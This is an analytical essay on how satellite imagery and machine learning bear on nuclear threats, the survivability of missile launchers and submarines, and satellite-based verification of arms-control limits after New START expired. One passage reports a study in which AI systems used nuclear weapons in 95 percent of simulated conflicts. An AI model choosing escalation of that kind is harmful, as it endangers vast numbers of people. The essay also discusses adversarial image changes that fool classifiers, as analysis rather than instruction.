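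This is a sensible use of Fearon's idea that actions are more informative than words. It could also calm the public. Withorne worries that nuclear threats work partly by frightening citizens, who then pressure their leaders. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) argues that satellite images from private sources can serve as a check on what governments say.

But three episodes are a small sample, and Russia used no nuclear weapon after the two large deployments or the small one. The October deployment also coincided with a nuclear exercise. Russia could fire a short-range nuclear weapon at Ukraine without sending any of these submarines to sea, so the count is useful evidence about preparations for a large nuclear war but weak evidence about a smaller attack. Withorne does not show that the images changed any government's decisions. Withorne discusses machine learning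 only as a future improvement that might count submarines every day at every port, instead of leaving an analyst to search through a few images.

### Capabilities and intentions

The months before Russia invaded Ukraine show that people can agree about a military build-up but disagree about what the army will do. Western governments watched the build-up in detail, and newspapers printed commercial images of it. American and British officials concluded that an invasion was likely. French military intelligence also tracked the build-up well, but thought Russia would be deterred by what France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, later called the "monstrous cost" of conquering Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought the Russians were making threats. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

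The French were right that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses, but wrong to expect that Vladimir Putin would therefore decide against it. More satellite images would have done little to change their minds, because they disagreed with the Americans about Putin's reasoning. The Americans had secret sources inside Russia's political and military leadership, according to US officials. Even so, they said for months that Putin had not yet decided whether to invade, and no sensor can detect an intention before a leader forms it.

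Accurate warning helped Ukraine and its supporters prepare, but it did not prevent the war. Perhaps the most consequential misreading was in Moscow, where leaders apparently expected to take Kyiv within days. According to Fearon's theory, information could correct this kind of misjudgment of an opponent's strength and resolve, but better software in Washington would not have corrected Moscow's.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) separates what machines do well from what they do badly by dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

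An analyst deciding whether to warn the government of an attack needs to know how likely the attack is and how much worse it would be to miss a real attack than to issue a false warning. If a miss would be 50 times as bad, the analyst should warn whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2 percent. If it would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Software might estimate the chance of an attack, but people have to decide how much worse a miss would be. Zelensky's government faced this decision in early 2022, when it complained that repeated American warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy.

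Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. In intelligence work, they argue, data are plentiful but judgment is difficult, so people and machines need to work together. They leave strategy mainly to humans because it has neither good data nor easy judgments. They also expect human work to increase, because someone has to interpret each new prediction and notice when a changed situation has made the old data irrelevant.

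Their argument is persuasive about image analysis, but it came before armed forces had language models that can write entire assessments in confident prose. Such a model still has no stake in the outcome, yet its text can look like judgment, and a hurried officer may adopt it. Wood and colleagues warn that decision support can strengthen automation bias and action bias, the urge to act instead of waiting. Even if human judgment becomes more important, people may not exercise more of it.

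Peters proposes a model that would forecast China's reactions from profiles of individual leaders, their assumed objectives and how much they seem to have at stake. But the objectives and stakes are largely what an intelligence service is trying to find out. If planners assume the wrong ones, the model will produce a precise percentage based on their mistake. Peters also mentions a 2026 King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts between nuclear powers. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite many crises, so a model that behaves like this would be a poor guide to what they would do.

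### What deception does to the picture

An adversary can also influence what the sensors pick up. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will not lift the fog of war and may thicken it. Lin (2025) explains why in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a largely admiring review. Some of the data will be wrong because of faulty equipment or enemy deception, so analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, and they cannot get that theory from the same unreliable data.

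Geist's other reason comes from computer science. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of objects. If ten objects might each be real or fake, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and with 50 objects there are more than a million billion. Extra sensors rule out some possibilities but also add to the computation. Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case, and that approximate answers may be good enough in ordinary cases. Geist's argument is therefore strong against claims that AI could see everything, but much weaker against using it for a limited task such as counting submarines in port.

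The side that hides also has the advantage of knowing its own forces. It can test decoys and jamming against its own simulated attacks, while the searching side has to guess what it will meet. For this reason, Geist thinks AI may help the hider more. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, lists deepfakes, false signals and radar deception among the methods of what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* concludes optimistically that such deception could keep nuclear deterrence intact, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying every missile.

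That is reassuring about second-strike forces, but it weakens the hope that AI will prevent misreading, because a government can use the same methods to hide preparations for an invasion or to fake them to win concessions. In Fearon's terms, fakes that are easy to produce make signals less informative, because a bluffer can send them too. Radio messages and videos will probably lose their value first. Moving real submarines or large stocks of medical supplies is still expensive, so analysts should give such movements more weight. American officials treated the delivery of blood supplies to the Ukrainian border as an important sign in 2022.

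### When one side sees more than the other

The best statistical evidence that surveillance prevents war is about satellites in general, not AI. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely when either country had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both did. Countries with satellites tend to be rich and powerful, and often have nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the effect. But Early and Gartzke say in an article for the Lowy Institute that the finding for countries facing attack holds after allowing for power, distance, alliances and rivalry.

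They think satellites calm both sides because the spying is open. A government planning a surprise attack knows that its target is watching and will probably notice the preparations. The target therefore has less reason to strike early out of fear. But a state that discovers a weakness in its enemy's defences is tempted to keep the discovery secret and attack, because revealing it would let the enemy fix the weakness.

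AI analysis of satellite images seems to be partly public and partly secret. Everyone knows that the satellites are overhead, but only their owner knows what its software can infer from the images. NATO says that SINBAD gives all its members a common picture, which may help them agree. Russia does not share that picture and cannot easily tell how much NATO has learned.

Better intelligence on one side can raise or lower the chance of war. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over $100 and both know that the odds of victory are even, but A does not know how willing B is to fight. War would cost a reluctant B $20, so it would concede up to $70 to avoid one. A determined B would lose only $5 and so would concede only $55. A can safely demand $55 or gamble on $70. Powell (2006) describes this "risk-return trade-off", in which asking for more brings a better deal if the other side gives in but makes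 war more likely. Since war is worth $30 to A, A does better on average by demanding $70 only if it thinks B is more than 62.5 percent likely to be reluctant.

Now give A a tool that judges B's resolve correctly 80 percent of the time.

| A's initial belief that B is reluctant | Chance of war without the tool | Chance of war with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 6% |
| 60% | 0% | 8% |

In the first row, A would have gambled without the tool, and using it often leads A to play safe instead. In the second row, A would have played safe without the tool, but now demands $70 whenever the tool indicates that B is reluctant, and that indication is sometimes wrong. A makes more money on average with the tool in both rows, so its government would want the tool even where it makes war more likely.

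A perfect tool would reduce the chance of war to zero in both rows, because A would always know exactly how much to demand. But in the second row it would also cost a reluctant B $15, because B would concede $70 instead of $55. B therefore has good reason to make itself look determined to the tool. The more often this deception works, the more often A will doubt the tool when B really is determined, and the less anyone gains from A's better intelligence.

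## How the same surveillance exposes nuclear forces to attack

The satellite images of Gadzhiyevo that helped analysts judge Russia's nuclear threats would also show an attacker which submarines it could hit in port. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate, and the attacker must first find the weapons. Surveillance that reassures one government can therefore frighten its rival, which cannot know how that government will use the images.

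### Hardening, hiding and numbers

States have protected their nuclear weapons in three main ways: hardening them in reinforced silos, hiding them by keeping them on the move or under the sea, and building so many that some would survive an attack. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Lieber and Press, argues that technology is undermining the first two and that arsenal reductions since the Cold War have weakened the third.

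The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. The improvement came from better guidance, not AI. But if silos no longer protect missiles, a state has to rely more on hiding them, and better sensors and software threaten its ability to do that.

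In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think the same search would go better now because radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved and data processing is faster. They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

Machine learning helps mainly by picking out the few images that seem to show a missile launcher. Horowitz describes how algorithms could combine several sources of data quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an American research effort to train software to spot North Korean launch preparations, and to track and target the missiles in a crisis. It also discusses General VanHerck's experiments, which he hoped would help leaders avoid war. Both depend on noticing unusual activity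 in satellite images.

### Finding and identifying a launcher

An attacker has to find a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it. If each of these five steps worked 95 percent of the time, about 23 out of 100 launchers would survive. For only one to survive, each step would have to work about 99.8 percent of the time.

Cameras are poor at finding launchers because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

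Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites that would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers only about a hundredth as much ground, so on these figures the cost per square kilometre has fallen by half at most. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

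Identifying launchers is harder. In a search of a whole country, there might be a million other vehicles for every launcher. A program that mistook just 0.01 percent of them for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Among 5,000 vehicles on the roads around a known missile base, the same program would produce, on average, one false target in every two searches. An attacker therefore gains a great deal from knowing where to look, so a defender gains from moving launchers away from their usual areas.

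Defenders can also use disguise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary heavy lorry. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other heavy lorries on Soviet roads. Tiny changes to an image can also make a neural network misclassify it, and a change that fools one network often fools others. A defender could therefore develop these changes on its own software without seeing the attacker's, though neither side could be sure they would work.

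The software may also overestimate its own accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor pointed almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. News of the test came out in 2021, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to current software. The overconfidence is the more lasting worry, because a government might rely on it when deciding to attack.

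### How far a launcher can drive

Even a correct sighting soon goes out of date. If a launcher can drive in any direction at speed v, and a weapon arrives after a delay t, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with an area of:

A = π × (v × t)²

A launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel up to 20 kilometres during a 30-minute delay, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. The table assumes, for illustration, that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3.5 kilometres.

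| Delay | Area the launcher could be in | Fewest warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 33 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 131 |

The true numbers would mostly be higher, because circular blasts have to overlap to leave no gaps. At 33 warheads each, 100 launchers would take 3,300 warheads, more than twice the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. A launcher confined to a single road is much easier to hit, because after 30 minutes it must be somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch, which six warheads could cover. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that it would take from several to a dozen warheads to hit a launcher on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off-road.

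Faster software would help the attacker only up to a point, because the target can keep moving during the missile's flight. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to confirm a sighting and the missile needs 25 minutes to arrive. Cutting the analysis to one minute would shrink the area where the target could be from about 4,200 to about 940 square kilometres. Cutting it to zero would still leave about 870.

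The attacker could reduce the delay by sending the missile new coordinates during its flight. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also cannot currently manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. A drone circling over the launcher could reduce the delay much further, but it would have to survive the enemy's air defences.

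### The chance of destroying every launcher

A single surviving missile could destroy a city if it got past any missile defences, so an attacker would want to destroy every launcher. If the attacker has a chance k of destroying each of N launchers, N × (1 − k) survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all N is k<sup>N</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 20 in a smaller force |
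|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly fail to destroy all of a state's 100 launchers. Even at 99 percent, at least one would probably survive. But a state with only 20 launchers has much more reason to worry, because an attacker with the same 95 percent chance against each would have a better than one-in-three chance of destroying them all.

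The outcomes would probably not be independent, since one countermeasure could save many launchers at once. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's system works as planned and destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability, and a 10 percent chance that the defender has a countermeasure that cuts that probability to 59 percent. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from 0.6 to 33 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that about 41 survive. Shared errors make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely. The attacker could not easily estimate these odds in advance because, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, the defender may not use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises.

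Firing a second warhead at the same target helps less when both warheads can miss for the same reason. Two warheads that each have a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo have a 99 percent chance together if their misses are independent. But if the first warhead misses a mobile launcher because the satellite was following a decoy, the second will miss too.

Horowitz doubts that better surveillance alone would make such an attack practical. The attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across what may be a very large country, send their positions to its own forces and strike before they moved. He thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, especially if the enemy was hiding its forces. He makes an exception for a surprise attack, launched before the enemy has begun to hide them.

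Large arsenals also give a wide margin for error. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* (2019) estimates that roughly 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian attack, and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American one. Better surveillance could greatly reduce these numbers and still leave enough warheads for a devastating retaliation.

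### Submarines

The sea is far harder to search. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a weakly magnetic submarine only within a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran consider a hypothetical quantum sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. Each would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole patrol area continuously would take almost four million. Searching the area once a day would take 10,000 drone aircraft or 100,000 underwater drones in constant operation. Machine learning may help to pick out a faint signal from noise, but it cannot detect a submarine outside the range of every sensor.

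Horowitz adds that underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, despite their small size and limited power. Communication is also difficult underwater, so a drone that found a submarine might struggle to report its position in time.

Submarines are easier to detect at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even these would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI. Fetter and Sankaran are somewhat more optimistic, and suggest that a line of quantum sensors could detect very quiet submarines in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Following a submarine after detecting it would be harder, because only a nuclear-powered drone could match its speed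 and endurance, and its crew could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

These arguments apply best to quiet submarines with plenty of ocean to hide in. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War, long before modern machine learning. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged China's Type 094 submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow waters, though China has had 15 years to improve since then. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a navy can also use better sensors to protect its submarines from the vessels and drones trying to track them.

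### What a frightened state might do

Recent assessments mostly agree that the largest nuclear forces are safe for now. In *The end of MAD*, Glaser (2025) introduces a set of studies on whether new technology could give a major power "damage limitation", the ability to destroy enough enemy weapons to limit the harm from retaliation. He concludes that American prospects for achieving this are "poor and declining". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also expected in 2025 that advanced states would keep key parts of their second-strike forces in the near term, but it was less confident about smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

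The worry persists in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which warns that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours. A state may also fear an attack that would probably fail, because it cannot inspect its rival's software. The rival might believe an inflated estimate like the one from the Air Force's program and attack because it overrates its chances.

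China has long had reason to take this threat seriously. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, thought simple countermeasures might defeat the radar satellites the United States was then proposing, but he could not guarantee that China's mobile missiles would survive an attack by the huge American arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reports that some Chinese strategists, like some Western scholars, thought an American first strike might destroy all of China's nuclear forces. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

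A larger arsenal makes a state safer from a disarming strike. If each launcher has an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, doubling the force from 100 to 200 raises the average number of survivors from 5 to 10. The chance of losing every launcher falls from 0.6 percent to about 0.004 percent. But the rival sees only that its opponent has twice as many missiles, and may build more of its own.

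Dispersing launchers and submarines only in a crisis is cheaper than keeping more of them on patrol all the time, but better surveillance makes it riskier. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who detects the preparations may see a last chance to strike before the weapons leave their bases. The rival might also mistake dispersal for preparation to attack. Keeping more forces on constant patrol could avoid these dangers, but it would create more chances for accidents.

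Launching on warning would save the missiles no matter how well the attacker had tracked them, but it would also make a false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 much more dangerous. A government might also authorise field commanders to launch if they lost contact with the capital, which would increase the risk of an unauthorised or mistaken attack. Horowitz recognises that a state might even strike first if it feared that AI-based tracking was about to expose its forces.

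Fear of losing nuclear forces does not always lead a state to use them. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including those by drones, as grounds for using nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Russia also has silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so these attacks did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A state with only a handful of launchers might react differently.

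Even a government with no plans for a first strike would find it hard to reassure its rivals, because it needs the same tools for conventional war. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how the search for mobile missiles is extending to nuclear forces. Lieber and Press conclude that American restraint would achieve little, since the United States will improve its sensors and precision weapons anyway. They recommend strengthening counterforce and avoiding cuts to the American arsenal, partly because the ability to destroy enemy weapons could protect Americans and their allies if deterrence failed. They acknowledge that this could set off arms races. If Glaser is right that damage limitation has poor prospects, the United States would run that risk for little protection.

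## Checking arms control agreements with satellites and AI

The satellites that could help an attacker find nuclear weapons can also help a government check that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit on them. If each side can see roughly what the other has, it has less reason to plan for the worst and build weapons it doesn't need. But since February 2026 the United States and Russia have had no such agreement to check.

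### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. On ten of these, inspectors went to working bases and could count the warheads on a missile they chose. The other eight were for places such as depots, test ranges and sites where the host had destroyed launchers.

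The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but its verification had broken down years earlier. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Inspections had already stopped. Both governments said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits. The expiry ended those limits and each side's duty not to interfere with the other's national technical means (the satellites and other sensors a state uses on its own to check compliance).

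Nothing comparable has replaced New START. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year. Just after it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August 2026, Washington had turned down Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

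On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The statement also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

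Satellites have helped countries check arms limits without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries observed its terms until 1986, using satellite images and other intelligence to check compliance. In January 2025, the US State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above New START's limits, although it had received no Russian data for almost two years. However, the judgment covered only large violations and probably drew on secret sources as well as satellites.

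### Satellite passes in place of visits

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for a successor to New START. Igor Morić is a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists. They propose an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits but drop the on-site inspections, which Russia opposes. States would deliberately show their weapons to satellites, whereas the old treaties only barred states from hiding them. Morić and Korda call this approach "cooperative technical means".

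For missile silos, the plan would work roughly like this:

1. Each side declares its bases and the number, type and location of its weapons, and reports any changes.
2. The inspecting side picks a silo and a period in which its satellites will pass overhead.
3. The other side opens the silo door during that period, while optical and radar satellites take images.
4. Between these displays, software searches routine images of the declared sites for changes and alerts analysts to anything unusual.
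5. Analysts review the alerts, and the two governments take unresolved cases to a joint commission.

Even when a silo's door is open, satellite images may not show whether there is a missile inside. The best ordinary commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, and nobody has established that this is enough. In one image of a submarine with its hatches open, five bumps in the tubes could be missile canisters or seals that keep out water. American spy satellites can resolve details of 10 centimetres or less, as a photograph that Trump published in 2019 showed. The country being inspected could make the task easier by lighting the silo, painting the missile a distinctive colour or putting a radar reflector in each empty silo.

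A cheating state could remove a missile before the display and put it back afterwards, but this takes time and heavy equipment. A study by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated in 2000 that loading a Russian SS-18 missile took about 12 hours. If satellites pass more than once every 12 hours, at least one should photograph the cranes and support vehicles, which are visible even in fairly coarse images. Morić's simulations suggest that commercial satellites alone now pass often enough.

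AI would have its largest role at air bases. Radar satellites would image each base regularly in any weather, and software would find the aircraft, classify them and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, a sharper optical satellite would photograph a code painted on each bomber's wings or fuselage, and analysts would compare the codes with the declared list. This seems a good division of labour, because the software does the repetitive counting while the final identification depends on a code anyone can read.

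Morić and Korda demonstrate the first half of this with 2020 images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base near Ryazan, from the German radar satellite TerraSAR-X. Software marked changes between passes and detected and classified the airplanes and helicopters. They present the result as an illustration and don't report how often the software missed or mislabelled aircraft.

A treaty would need those figures. Even if software identified each aircraft correctly 99 percent of the time, it would make at least one mistake in about 18 percent of images of a base with 20 aircraft, assuming the errors were independent. The software would also have to work on images unlike those it was trained on. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) examines that problem. Carlos Villamil Lopez, who co-wrote the paper, also helped analyse the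 Dyagilevo images.

### Launchers are easier to count than warheads

| Item | What satellites can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | New construction, open doors, loading equipment | Whether a closed silo holds a missile |
| Bombers | Number and type parked outside | Aircraft in hangars, and what any of them carry |
| Missile submarines | Number in port | What is in the closed tubes |
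| Mobile launchers | Vehicles on display at their base | Vehicles under cover or on patrol |
| Warheads on missiles | An upper limit, if the owner uncovers them | Which are real and which are decoys |
| Stored warheads | Building work and traffic at the site | How many there are |

New silos are very hard to hide. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021 private analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Factories for mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are few and well known, so governments can watch what comes out of them.

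Both countries could expand fastest by putting more warheads on missiles they already have, which takes far less time than building new silos. Morić and Korda warn that this might double the number of deployed warheads within a few years. Satellites are much better at counting silos than warheads, so they are worst at tracking the fastest kind of expansion.

One solution is a counting rule that assigns every missile of a given type a fixed number of warheads. New START did this with bombers, counting each as one warhead whatever it carried. Such a rule makes counting easy but doesn't show how many warheads a missile really has. Alternatively, the host could remove the nose cone of a missile chosen by the other side and let satellites photograph the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. Some might be decoys, but a state rarely gains by passing off decoys as warheads, so the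 count is still a useful upper limit. It applies only to the missile on display that day. To be confident about the others, the inspecting side would have to watch the silos for an unusual amount of supposed maintenance.

Some arms control checks need instruments on the ground because cameras cannot detect the relevant difference, however good the software analyzing the images. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

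UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, tested a similar method in Switzerland on 8 March 2023. Podvig (2023) explains in *Summary of the Menzingen Verification Experiment* that the aim was to practise confirming that a storage site held no nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* describes radiation measurements on two containers, one empty and the other holding depleted uranium projectiles. The device correctly cleared the first and detected an anomaly in the second. Satellite images helped monitor whether the site stayed locked down but did not replace the measurements.

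Radar satellites can provide some evidence about warheads in storage. They record the distance to the ground as well as the strength of the reflection, so comparing two passes can reveal disturbed soil or tyre tracks that an ordinary photograph would not show. Analysts used this method to trace military vehicles near the Russian town of Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to a storage site, heavy enough that a lorry would move them but wind would not. The next radar image would show that the chains had moved, though not what the lorry was carrying.

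This gap affects the two countries unequally. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons, which mostly have shorter ranges, and the United States has about 200. New START did not cover these weapons. They are the ones American governments have most wanted to add to the next treaty, and they are among the hardest to count from space.

### How many alerts analysts would have to resolve

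Suppose satellites photograph 500 declared sites every day, and the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the images in which nothing is amiss. The number of false alerts in a year would be:

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180

Investigating 180 alerts a year, or about one every two days, would occupy only one analyst for most of the year if each took a full day. Asking the other government to explain all of them would be much harder, since 180 queries is ten times the number of inspections New START allowed each year. Analysts would therefore need to resolve most alerts themselves with sharper images or a second pass. If they could dismiss 95 percent, diplomats would have nine a year to raise with the other government.

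Engineers could also make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. Suppose it gives each image a suspicion score, the scores of harmless images follow a bell curve, and a violation raises the score by three standard deviations.

| Harmless images flagged | False alerts per year | Chance of missing a violation visible for one day | Chance of missing one visible for seven days |
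|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18 | 76% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 54% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,800 | 25% | Under 0.01% |

Limited to 180 false alerts a year, this software would miss more than half of the violations that appear in a single image. It would do far better against anything visible for a week, because it would have seven chances to detect it. Even mediocre software should detect a silo, which takes months to build, but it might miss a crew loading a missile, which could take half a day. The last column assumes that errors on different days are independent, which is doubtful because a tent that hides the evidence on Monday will probably hide it on Tuesday too.

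As with missile warnings, most alerts would be false because real violations are rare. The great advantage is that governments don't have to decide within eight minutes, so they can wait for another image and accept many more false alerts than they could from an early warning system. The main danger is political. Patton and Podvig (2025) point out in *Verification Without a Treaty* that the same facts could lead to an accusation of cheating or a quiet consultation, depending on the politics of the moment. A minister who wanted to leave an agreement could cite some of the many unresolved alerts as justification.

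Agencies that already use such software would be the best source of real error rates. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) write that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections. They add that the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions. Morić and Korda report that the IAEA compares series of radar images to detect undeclared activity between observations. These accounts are second-hand and give no error rates, so they are evidence that inspectors find the tools worth trying but not that the tools work well.

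### Proving compliance without revealing targets

A government that intends to keep its word may still refuse monitoring, because the access a rival needs to judge its compliance may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement is possible only if one side can safely allow enough monitoring to reassure the other.

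Mobile launchers depend on staying hidden, so coded markings that satellites can read would help an attacker as much as an inspector. The problem is smaller for silos, because rivals already know where they are. Morić and Korda propose displaying the markings on mobile launchers only at the base and letting crews cover or remove them before going on patrol. An inspector could then count the launchers without being able to follow them.

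Better software does not automatically make this bargain easier. Vaynman calls for "demonstrable control" over the information that monitoring collects, meaning that the inspected state can confirm what the other side has learned. This is nearly impossible with satellites. A program that searches for illegal missile loading could also work out how long crews take to disperse their launchers, and a rival could reanalyse today's images with better software in 2036. Daley argues that, for agreements to limit AI computing, technically stronger monitoring can reduce the range of terms that states would accept. Stronger monitoring of missile bases could easily have the same effect.

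Still, a state can sometimes prove that it is keeping an agreement while keeping other information secret. Patton and Podvig imagine a country with 300 silos that promises to load no more than 100. An attacker that wants to aim two warheads at every loaded silo needs 600 warheads if it doesn't know which silos are loaded, but only 200 if inspections reveal them. The country would therefore like to prove that 200 silos are empty without revealing which ones.

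To do this, the country makes a secret list of the 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry, a code that commits the country to the entry without revealing it. Every six months, a source of random numbers that nobody can rig, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks two entries. The country reveals both and opens one of the two silos, again chosen at random, for satellites to photograph. The satellites might not need to see to the bottom, because missiles need controlled conditions and a country would be unlikely to leave the cover open for long with one inside. After ten years the draws would have revealed at most 40 silos, and if the missiles had not moved, the attacker would still need at least 520 warheads.

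This scheme is clever, but the country could cheat by listing some silos twice. Suppose it had secretly loaded 150 silos. It could fill its list of 200 with the 150 that were empty, entering 50 of them twice. The draw picks two entries to catch such repeats, but Patton and Podvig admit that the chance of finding one is small. In this case it would be about 0.25 percent per draw, or 5 percent over ten years. The country would need some other way to prove that all its entries were different.

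Patton and Podvig would hold the draw a day before the display, which they think leaves too little time to remove a missile. But a day could be enough if removal takes about as long as loading, which Sandia estimated at 12 hours. Satellites would still have to look for cranes between the draw and the display.

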